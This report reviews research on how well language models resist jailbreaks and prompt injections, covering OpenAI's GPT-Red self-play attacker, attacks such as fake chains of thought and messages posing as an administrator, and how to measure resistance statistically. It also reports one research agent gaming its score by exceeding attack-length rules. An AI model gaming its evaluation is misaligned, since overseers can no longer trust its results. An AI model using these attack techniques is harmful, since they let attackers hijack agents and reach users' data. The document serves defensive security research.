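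However, the comparison covers only two systems, and the time to a first success depends partly on luck and on who is trying. The institute's staff also had more experience by the second test, so the true difference in difficulty could be larger than 40-fold.

The comparison also can't show whether the underlying model became more resistant. The institute links the progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly, but only safety training changes the model. A later release date doesn't imply an effect of scale either, since the institute found that general capability barely predicts resistance.

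Progress was also uneven. Some very recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. Biology was defended best, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Protection varied by subject partly because a company may build a monitor for only one subject and rely on the model's own refusals for the rest.

Models with openly available weights are the hardest to defend. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply train away its refusals and run it without filters, and the developer can't fix copies that have already been downloaded. For such models, resistance to jailbreaks mostly protects against people who don't bother to modify them.

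Seven hours is not much for a determined attacker, but the delay can still be useful. If the most capable systems are well defended, dangerous abilities reach most people only once less well-defended systems become as capable, and governments and companies can use the time until then to prepare.

Later tests show the same pattern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent.

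In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If programs can generate these jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break. The computation required and the number of queries a provider allows before it intervenes would matter more.

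### GPT-6 Astra without its filters

Developers can test a model's resistance to jailbreaks separately from the filters around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often several models refused a fixed set of adversarial prompts with the production safeguards off. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models from the same family as Astra.

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
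|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

OpenAI tested the models on prompts that attacker programs had written to jailbreak past GPT models. This guaranteed low scores for older models and helps make Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol look enormous. A fair comparison would also include prompts optimised against Astra, on which Astra would presumably do worse. The table is good evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but not that it resists attacks aimed at Astra itself.

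As a partial test of novelty, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker program whose output had not gone into the training data. The card gives only the combined rates for both attackers, but even if all of Astra's failures on cybersecurity came from the unfamiliar one, Astra would still have refused 83% of that attacker's prompts. For high-risk biology, the corresponding figure is about 95%. The resistance evidently carried over to another attacker, though two programs can easily find attacks from the same families.

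OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that converse with the model and change their approach based on its replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. These attackers were quite different from the ones in training, and Astra did better against them than earlier models. This is stronger evidence than the fixed prompts, because the attackers could adapt to Astra.

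In four of the table's five rows, resistance rises through the model range, from Luna to Sol to Astra. OpenAI says that all three use the same types of data and training, so the pattern is consistent with more capable models benefiting more from similar safety training. But it's unclear whether scale is the cause, because OpenAI doesn't give the models' sizes and may have trained each for a different amount of time. In the fifth row, cybersecurity, Luna did better than Sol, which OpenAI thinks may partly reflect Luna's tendency to refuse more requests of every kind.

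The comparison between generations suggests that training explains the newer model's resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-6 Luna refused far more of the biology jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it scored lower on all of OpenAI's tests for a high level of biological capability. The prompts were biased against the older model, so the size of this difference means little, but its direction is still hard to explain by capability.

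Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had greatly strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra, according to its account of the work before Astra's release. A low score for GPT-5.6 without its filters therefore doesn't mean that the product, with its filters, was easy to break.

In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the average share of attack queries that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Results were less favourable in an outside test by Gray Swan, which ran 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 contests on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

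The number of attempts could explain much of the difference between the two Astra results. If each query had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the difference may come from harder attacks, since people developed Gray Swan's in a contest. They developed them against other models, months before Astra came out, so the 8.5% could understate the success of attackers who adapt to Astra.

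### What the filters add

OpenAI runs several filters in sequence around Astra. In higher-risk uses, a classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block it. In all conversations, a fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the content with a detailed list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek such answers.

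The benefit of adding a filter depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the model. The probability that a harmful answer reaches the user is

$$P(\mathrm{harm}) = P(\mathrm{model\ complies})\times P(\mathrm{filter\ misses}\mid \mathrm{model\ complies})$$

Suppose on some set of attacks the model complies 5% of the time and the filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If their failures are unrelated, 0.25% of attacks get through. If the filter misses exactly the harmful answers the model gives, it blocks none of them and 5% of attacks get through. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to keep their failures unrelated.

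An adaptive attacker can undo some of this advantage by searching for inputs that defeat both layers. Even at a success rate of 0.25%, an attacker who tried unrelated attacks would need about 400 attempts on average, and one who learned from each failure would probably need fewer. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through several filters combined. Banning users after a few dozen suspicious messages could do more against such an attacker than adding another filter.

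OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra's full set of safeguards come close to testing each grade of novelty in turn:

- Repeats of previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model turns known software flaws into attacks.
- Systematic variations on established attacks also produced none.
- Searches for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got the system to help with developing exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them.

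The known attacks and their variants failed, but some new attacks worked. The results aren't quite comparable, because the known attacks and variants counted as successful only if they produced a working exploit. The new attacks are described only as getting the system to help, and might still have failed to produce an exploit.

The search was also much larger than most attackers could run. One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class processors, or about 23 years on a single one, not counting the attacker programs. The testers could also read the model's chain of thought and the filters' internal policies, which customers can't see. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep learning model, and that it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

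Four private companies also tried to jailbreak the protected system. They could see which layer had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users can't. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

Those criteria account for how useful the jailbroken model remains. The testers first measure how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak makes available, then how much ability the model loses when they use it. Suppose a model could complete 80 of 100 hacking tasks without its safeguards. One jailbreak gets it to attempt all 100 but impairs it so much that it completes only 10. Another works on only half of the tasks but doesn't affect the model's ability, so it completes 40. The second jailbreak is more dangerous because it yields four times as many completed tasks, even though its ASR is half as high. A report that no jailbreak met the criteria therefore doesn't rule out jailbreaks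 that produced forbidden but less useful answers.

The stronger protection also blocks more harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent plain requests to a protected version of Astra. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

### When filters hide a weaker model

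Tests of a whole product can miss a weakness in the model inside it. SecureBio tested several versions of Astra's successor in the weeks before its release on 17 November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One benchmark contains requests for help with evading biological screening, and every version with full production safeguards refused all of them.

With the external biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused and was less resistant than earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had been under the same conditions. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. One of these refused every request in the benchmark with the classifiers off.

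These were direct, undisguised requests, so the episode isn't evidence about novel jailbreaks. It does show that a developer can't assume a new model will keep its predecessor's refusals. The developer fixed the behaviour on this benchmark within a week, but it had just heard about the test, so perfect refusal there shows only that the model refuses known requests. An outsider would need to try new ones to find out whether the model had learned anything more general.

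## Can automated red teaming during training close the gap?

Training a model against an automated attacker can make it resist almost everything that attacker tries, but attackers trained elsewhere still succeed. The best evidence comes from GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) that OpenAI trained against an attacker model called GPT-Red and released in July 2026.

Automated red teaming is older than most of the attacks in this field. Human testers are expensive, which limits how many tests they write and how varied those tests are. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had language models write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. They tried several ways of generating questions, from simple prompting to reinforcement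 learning, which produced questions of differing variety and difficulty.

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for succeeding, so once the attacker finds a trick that works, training encourages it to repeat that trick. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note in the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that attackers trained this way tend to produce attacks with little diversity. A model that trains on thousands of copies of one trick learns to resist that trick, but not necessarily others.

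### What GPT-Red can see and change

GPT-Red mostly attacks by prompt injection. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to plan a village fête, and the agent searches the web for tents. GPT-Red can rewrite one search result to try to make the agent send the guest list to a stranger. It can't change the user's message, the agent's standing instructions or the search tool.

Wallace and colleagues describe roughly this threat model. The attacker may edit a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. It is usually given the user's latest message and the original text of the part it can edit, and it may query the defender a limited number of times. The objectives in training included leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files.

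After a query, GPT-Red sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did in response, often with the probability the defender gave each token. Few outsiders get that much information from a commercial product, so GPT-Red's attacks may be stronger than an outsider's. But a real attacker could also plant text on several web pages at once, which the threat model doesn't cover.

GPT-Red queries the defender through a tool. It saves a draft attack in a file and submits it. The tool inserts the text at the fixed position, runs the defender from there and returns the outcome with comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and try again. Wallace and colleagues tested this set-up with an attacker that had no special training. Refining an attack over successive queries broke more cases than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number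 of queries.

### The training loop

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders learn at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, a starting set of files and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a position for the attack, usually in a tool's output, and gives the attacker an objective.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one. The system discards the earlier drafts.
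4. Programs and language models check whether the submitted attack obeys the rules.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two rewards are not exact opposites. If each reward were simply 0 or 1, an indirect injection would be scored like this:

| What happens | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
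|---|---|---|
| The defender follows the planted instruction | 1 | 0 |
| The defender ignores it and finishes the user's task | 0 | 1 |
| The defender ignores it but abandons the user's task | 0 | 0 |
| The attack breaks the rules | 0 | Not applicable |

The third row matters because a defender could otherwise become perfectly safe by stopping work whenever it encountered anything odd. Wallace and colleagues report in the accompanying post that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests.

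The checks in step 4 stop the attacker from cheating. For instance, an attacker might easily fool the defender by altering the format of the search tool's output, but someone who controls only a web page couldn't do that. The checks may also enforce a maximum length or a particular data format. For jailbreaks, the system rejects conversations that a real user would be unlikely to have. It also rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and ask only for something superficial, such as a translation, because the answer would tell the user nothing new.

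During training, the attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly as the attacker found an approach that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Early attacks included plain orders to ignore previous instructions. Later ones were more elaborate. In one, which Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought, the planted text resembles the defender's own reasoning, and the defender acts on it as if it were.

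A controlled experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model gives the cleanest evidence that self-play helps. Wallace and colleagues trained the defender against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker with the query tool, or an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained with self-play improved fastest and ended with the highest resistance to direct injections in separate tests. Results for GPT-5.6 are harder to interpret because it differs from its predecessors in much more than its safety training.

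### Why several defenders kept the attacks varied

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem by training the attacker against many defenders that were robust to different attacks.

Suppose one attack works 60% of the time on one defender and 5% of the time on each of two others. Repeating that attack is a good strategy against the first defender alone, but it succeeds only 23% of the time on average if the attacker meets all three equally often. An attacker that first probes for each defender's weakness and succeeds half the time would do more than twice as well, so training against all three favours probing.

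To check that this happened, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many didn't work on the others, so the attacker had adapted to its targets. The other evidence that the attacks were varied comes from reading them, and "varied" is a loose standard. Nine defenders from one company may share weaknesses, and the attacker gets no extra reward for finding a second kind of attack on a defender it can already beat.

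OpenAI built the final version of GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training.

### GPT-Red against people and live systems

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human testers in a copy of the late-2025 indirect injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, and the humans found one in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or objectives.

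Training explains only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human participants on this measure when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and clearly better when it could query the target many times. GPT-Red, which was trained through self-play, did better still.

The benefit of training was clearest on difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy scenarios in a set of ten data-theft tests against a coding agent, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The researchers ran each attacker three times.

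GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red's three objectives were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It practised on a close simulation, then achieved all three on the real agent by making its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Most attackers wouldn't have such a good simulation, but the test shows that attacks found in simulation can work on a live product.

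OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that its skills don't reach real attackers. This also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

### How new were the attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted?

Resistance to known injections rose over several model generations. Training first used GPT-Red's precursors with GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the post. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of known attacks that each model resisted. "Connectors" link a model to services such as email and calendars.

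| Known injections in | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search and function calls (stronger attacks) | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

Fake chains of thought are the clearest case of training turning a novel attack into a known one. An early version of GPT-Red discovered these attacks, and an outside research group found them independently at about the same time. OpenAI could then train against them before the next release. In OpenAI's benchmark, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

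Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that differed from its training data in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | The particular attacks | 0.05% succeeded against Sol |
| The most successful half of a set of GPT-Red attacks | Stronger attacks from a familiar attacker | Over 50% resisted |
| Held-out datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | The tasks, and for coding the whole domain | Over 50% resisted, with a best result of 89% across all held-out tests |
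| A fresh search by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | The scenarios, and attacks adapted to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the late-2025 contest | Attacks written by people for older models | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The second row shows most directly how far the training carries over. The team trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They chose the test attacks for their success against another model, which partly accounts for a low score, and some labeling errors make 100% unreachable. Even so, training on the weaker attacks gave only partial protection against stronger ones from the same source.

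Leaving out agentic coding made the test harder in one way, because GPT-5.6 had never faced injections in that setting during this training. But the attack's mechanism could still be familiar, since a fake administrator message works in much the same way in a code file as in an email. The team separated its training and test attacks by strength, dataset and domain. Testing resistance to new kinds of attack would require leaving out a whole family of mechanisms, which the team didn't describe doing.

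The fresh search is more realistic because GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 without any outside filters. But the rate of under 4% is an average over attempts, so an attacker who kept trying would succeed more often. GPT-5.6 had also already trained on attacks from GPT-Red.

The perfect score against human attacks is the least informative result. People wrote those attacks in late 2025 for models that have since been replaced, and the attacks were old by July 2026. Gray Swan's human attacks from early 2026 were not written for GPT-5.6 either, but they had an estimated success rate of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. None of OpenAI's published injection tests let human attackers search for new weaknesses in GPT-5.6 itself.

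### Attackers that GPT-5.6 had not trained against

The most useful independent test comes from *Climbing the Hill*, by Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Pennsylvania State and Purdue universities. They trained an attacker model with only 4 billion parameters and tried it on 560 injection cases involving shopping, software repositories and everyday tasks.

| Target | Did the attacker train against it? | ASR, one attempt | ASR, ten attempts |
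|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |

Two earlier training methods, applied directly to Luna and Terra, produced attackers that never succeeded. A tester who used only those methods would have reported perfect resistance for a model that a better attacker of the same size broke almost every time.

In OpenAI's own tests, Luna looked slightly safer than Terra, but the university team's attacker broke Luna about twice as often as Terra within ten attempts. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, a system card update in August gave average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The tasks differed, which may explain part of the reversal. But if both models had learned to resist GPT-Red, similar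 scores against OpenAI's attacks would be unsurprising and would be little evidence of how well each resists an unfamiliar attacker.

Here a small model trained specifically for attacking beat much more capable models, whereas in the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, attackers with less general ability than their targets usually did badly. A developer therefore can't assume that only the owner of a frontier model could mount such attacks.

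GPT-6 Luna did about twice as well as GPT-5.6 Luna, but the attacker had trained only against GPT-5.6 Luna. When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, another model unfamiliar to it, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. An attacker trained against GPT-6 Luna would probably also do considerably better than 47.3% against that model.

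GPT-5.5 also had some training against GPT-Red's precursors, and it shows the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested it on 1,024 web-browsing tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% of them, and revised versions succeeded on 65.23% within 64 attempts. Attackers succeeded 28.52% of the time when they wanted GPT-5.5 to change something in an application, and 81.43% of the time when they only wanted to alter its answer.

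### Stronger models make stronger attackers

Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which training against a robust model improves the next attacker, and training against that attacker makes the next model more robust. Outsiders can also use better models for attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues measured how much this helps.

The researchers tested Google's Gemini models and several open ones, but no GPT models. Human attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The researchers then built 100 new scenarios in which the attacker had to trigger an action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood-pressure reading for someone who wanted to book a tutor. The actions were mostly harmless in themselves, so a model had to detect that the instruction came from a source with no authority, rather than rely on detecting harm.

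With Google's filters off, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack of up to 150 queries by three weaker Gemini models. Against a copy of itself, Argon resisted in 87 scenarios when the attacker had up to 150 queries and in 66 at the full budget of up to 320. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each resisted in only one scenario.

Harmless objectives may have made the attacker's job easier, since a model that would refuse to send out a password might still log a blood-pressure reading. The comparison between attackers doesn't have this problem, because all four had the same objectives. A model trained against last year's attacker may therefore score perfectly against it but fail once someone attacks with this year's model. Starting each new attacker from the best available model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, at least keeps the training attacks up to date.

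### Where GPT-Red had less practice

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks, and images. GPT-5.6's results fit that account. In OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August versions were also about as resistant as their recent predecessors. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its pre-launch tests, often within hours.

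Comparing injections with jailbreaks helps separate the effect of training from that of capability. GPT-5.6 was more capable than earlier models, but its resistance rose mainly against injections, the attacks GPT-Red had been trained on. If greater capability were enough to explain the gain, jailbreak resistance should have risen too. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI was still revising its jailbreak test and describes the results as directional.

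GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6, including in longer interactions, and OpenAI credits new safety training. The weakness in GPT-5.6 may therefore have come from gaps in what its training covered, which more training can fix. But people still have to decide what to cover. Self-play searches only within the settings, objectives and rules that people give it, so an attack outside them never earns a reward. Wallace and colleagues similarly note, in comparing GPT-Red with human testers, that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

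### Agents that devise attack algorithms

Automation can also improve the programs that search for attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and had them develop better ones.

They tested the new algorithms on two open models. One was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that acts as a filter. On 40 harmful requests that the agents hadn't used in development, the best new algorithm got past it 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the best existing one. The other was Meta's injection-resistant SecAlign 70B. The best new algorithms succeeded against it on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after careful tuning. The agents had developed those algorithms on unrelated models and on a task that didn't involve prompt injection.

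The agents mostly combined parts of published algorithms and adjusted their settings. Their few original ideas were mainly ways to restart a stuck search. They depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. With the full library, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its error on the development task to 0.12, but when it started from a single method, it got no lower than 2.12. One agent also began to game the scoring once it had run out of real improvements, for example by using longer attack strings than the rules allowed. This improved its development score but not its results on new cases.

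These algorithms need access to a model's internal calculations, so they can't be run directly against a commercial product such as GPT-5.6. The threat is more immediate for open models. The attacks belong to a family that dates to GCG in 2023, and many developers have had time to train against it. Even so, a better search within that family was enough to defeat a model built to resist injections.

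## How should a campaign measure resistance to known and novel attacks?

A campaign can measure resistance to known and novel attacks separately if its organisers control which attacks each model trains on, then give the same testers the same budget against every model. No study described so far did all of this, so the design below combines parts of several.

The example throughout is an invented ticket company whose assistant must never help anyone forge a concert ticket. The company wants to know whether a larger model would resist attacks better than its small one.

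### State the harm before choosing the attacks

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measured rates must be accurate estimates of them, which they call measurement validity. They recommend a threat model that specifies what counts as success, the range of harmful requests that matter, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

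The ticket company might count an attack as successful if the answer would help someone make a ticket that passes the scanner at the gate. The requests cover paper tickets, phone tickets and wristbands. The attacker has an ordinary account, sees only the assistant's replies and can send up to ten messages per attempt.

Someone who knows the policy should check every request against it before testing starts. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high success rate on these ten is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

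### Make each attack family known to one model and novel to another

The models should share their pretraining data, safety data and reward, and differ only in size. Three or more sizes would be better than two, with at least two training runs at each size to account for random variation in training. The example uses two sizes to keep the arithmetic short.

Before safety training, the company sorts the attacks it has collected into eight families by mechanism and freezes the list. It could then train on some families and hold out the rest, but the held-out attacks might simply be stronger than the ones used in training.

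Niloy and Rahaman's results show how much the choice of held-out attack family can matter. Obfuscated requests succeeded 60% of the time against both Llama-3.2-3B and the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Hypothetical framing succeeded 82% of the time against the smaller model and 26% against the larger. The larger model would therefore have looked much better if hypothetical framing had been held out, but no better if obfuscation had been. The two models come from different releases and nobody has checked the judge against human labels, but the choice of family would affect the comparison even with perfect data.

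A better design is to train two copies of each model size, using attack families 1 to 4 in one copy's safety training and families 5 to 8 in the other's. Each family is then known for one copy and novel for the other, so differences in strength between families cancel out in the averages. This requires twice as much safety training. A company that can't do this should at least report results for each family separately. Outsiders can use the same design by doing their own safety training on open base models of several sizes, which also lets them know which attacks were used in that training.

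Somebody has already thought of the held-out attack families, so the campaign also needs a fresh search, in which testers look for new attacks after the company has finalized the training data. Reviewers who don't know which attempts worked then sort all of them by mechanism, including the failures, which are needed to calculate a success rate for new families.

### Give every model the same attack budget

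Every model should face the same number of attempts, messages per attempt and hours, and the same amount of computation. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of an unequal comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies a model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG. But their method drew 392 answers per request and counted the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer.

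The campaign should also send each request unaltered, as many times as testers are allowed to try each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer judged harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for their best jailbreak with about the same number of attempts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that much of the jailbreak's success came from repetition.

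Testers should also write their own prompts for both known and novel attacks, working from a short description of each attack family. If the known attacks came from a fixed list while testers improvised the novel ones, a difference in success rates could come from the improvising. A fixed list is still useful for checking later versions of the model.

The ticket company hires 50 testers. Each makes 20 attempts in each of the four combinations of model size and attack type, which gives 1,000 attempts per combination. A program hides which model they are attacking and randomizes the order, because testers improve with practice and may reuse a trick from one model on the next. A model's style can still reveal which model it is, so the company asks testers at the end to guess which was larger. If most guess correctly, the test wasn't blind.

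### Compare the changes on two scales

Suppose the campaign finds these success rates:

| Attacks | Small model | Large model | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 40% | 5% | −35 | −2.54 |
| Novel | 60% | 55% | −5 | −0.20 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 30 | 2.33 |

The log-odds of a success rate *p* are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

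For known attacks, the odds of success fall from 2:3 to 1:19, a factor of 12.7 (natural logarithm 2.54). For novel attacks, they fall from 3:2 to 11:9, a factor of 1.2. On both scales, the large model improves far more against known attacks.

Percentage points and log-odds can give different answers about which kind of resistance grew more. Suppose a third, still larger model has success rates of 0.5% on known attacks and 45% on novel ones. Compared with the large model, it improves by 4.5 points on known attacks and 10 points on novel ones, so resistance to novel attacks grew more in percentage points. In log-odds, the improvements are 2.35 and 0.40, so resistance to known attacks grew more. The change in percentage points doesn't reflect that the known-attack rate started at 5%, with little room to fall, or that successes became ten times rarer. It does give the number of harmful answers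 prevented, 45 per thousand attempts for known attacks and 100 for novel ones, which the change in log-odds leaves out.

Percentage points also depend heavily on the budget. If every request were equally hard and testers had twice as many tries, the four rates would become 64%, 10%, 84% and 80%. The difference between the changes would grow from 30 points to 50, but in log-odds it would grow only from 2.33 to 2.51. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the percentages, measured at a budget real attackers might have. Log-odds are better for comparing campaigns with somewhat different budgets.

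A real comparison shows a similar pattern. Between the smallest and largest of the three Qwen2.5 models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, GCG's success rate fell by 26 percentage points and that of ready-made templates fell by 5. In log-odds, the falls are about 3.6 and 1.8, a much smaller contrast. Both attacks started at 99%, where log-odds are very sensitive to rounding. Both were also public, so this is a difference between types of attack and not necessarily between known and novel ones.

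### Count testers and families as well as attempts

A thousand attempts by 50 people contain less information than a thousand attempts by a thousand people, because a skilled tester succeeds again and again. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in results that lies between testers. If each tester makes *m* of the *n* attempts, the attempts are worth

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

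independent ones. With 20 attempts each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 1,000 attempts are worth about 345.

This changes the conclusion about novel attacks. With 1,000 independent attempts on each model, the 95% interval for the five-point improvement would run from about 1 to 9 points, and the company would announce a small gain. With 345 independent attempts, the interval runs from about −2 to 12 points, which includes no improvement. The 35-point improvement on known attacks is clear in both cases.

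In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

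Attack families are clusters too, and there are far fewer of them than testers. However many attempts the testers make, the effective number can't exceed the number of clusters divided by the within-cluster correlation, ρ. That limit is 500 for 50 testers with a correlation of 0.1, but 40 for eight families with a correlation of 0.2. A 55% success rate from 40 independent observations is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so adding a ninth family would improve the estimate's precision more than another thousand attempts in the first eight. The formula is only rough with so few clusters, which is another reason to publish results for each family separately.

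The comparison between models is less uncertain than either rate alone, because the same testers use the same requests and attack families on both. Miller recommends analysing these paired differences. If the two models' results have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. For the ticket company, the interval for novel attacks would shrink to about 0 to 10 points, which would still not settle the question.

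One statistical model can handle all of this at once:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\mathrm{success}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{large} + \beta_2\,\mathrm{novel} + \beta_3\,(\mathrm{large}\times\mathrm{novel}) + u_{\mathrm{tester}} + v_{\mathrm{family}} + w_{\mathrm{request}}$$

"Large" and "novel" are each 1 or 0, and the last three terms allow for differences between testers, families and requests. If those differences were negligible, β<sub>3</sub> would be 2.33, the difference between the two changes in log-odds. The regression should also let the effect of size vary between families. Otherwise it will treat eight families as if they were thousands of separate tests of that effect.

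Organisers should work out beforehand how many attempts they need. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, calculates how many test items give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size. By the usual formula, telling a 60% attack success rate from 55% takes about 1,530 independent attempts per model, or about 4,400 with the ticket company's clustering. Telling 40% from 5% takes about 20. A campaign of ordinary size can therefore detect a large gain on known attacks but miss a modest one on novel attacks, so "no significant improvement on novel attacks" may only mean that the campaign was too small.

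The library also corrects for multiple comparisons. If a company checks ten families separately at the usual 5% threshold and nothing has changed, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

### When nobody succeeds

Suppose testers make 300 role-play attempts on the large model and all of them fail. The ordinary formula for a standard error gives zero here, as if the company were certain that no such attack could work. A more sensible approach is to find the highest success rate that would still produce 300 failures 5% of the time:

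$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

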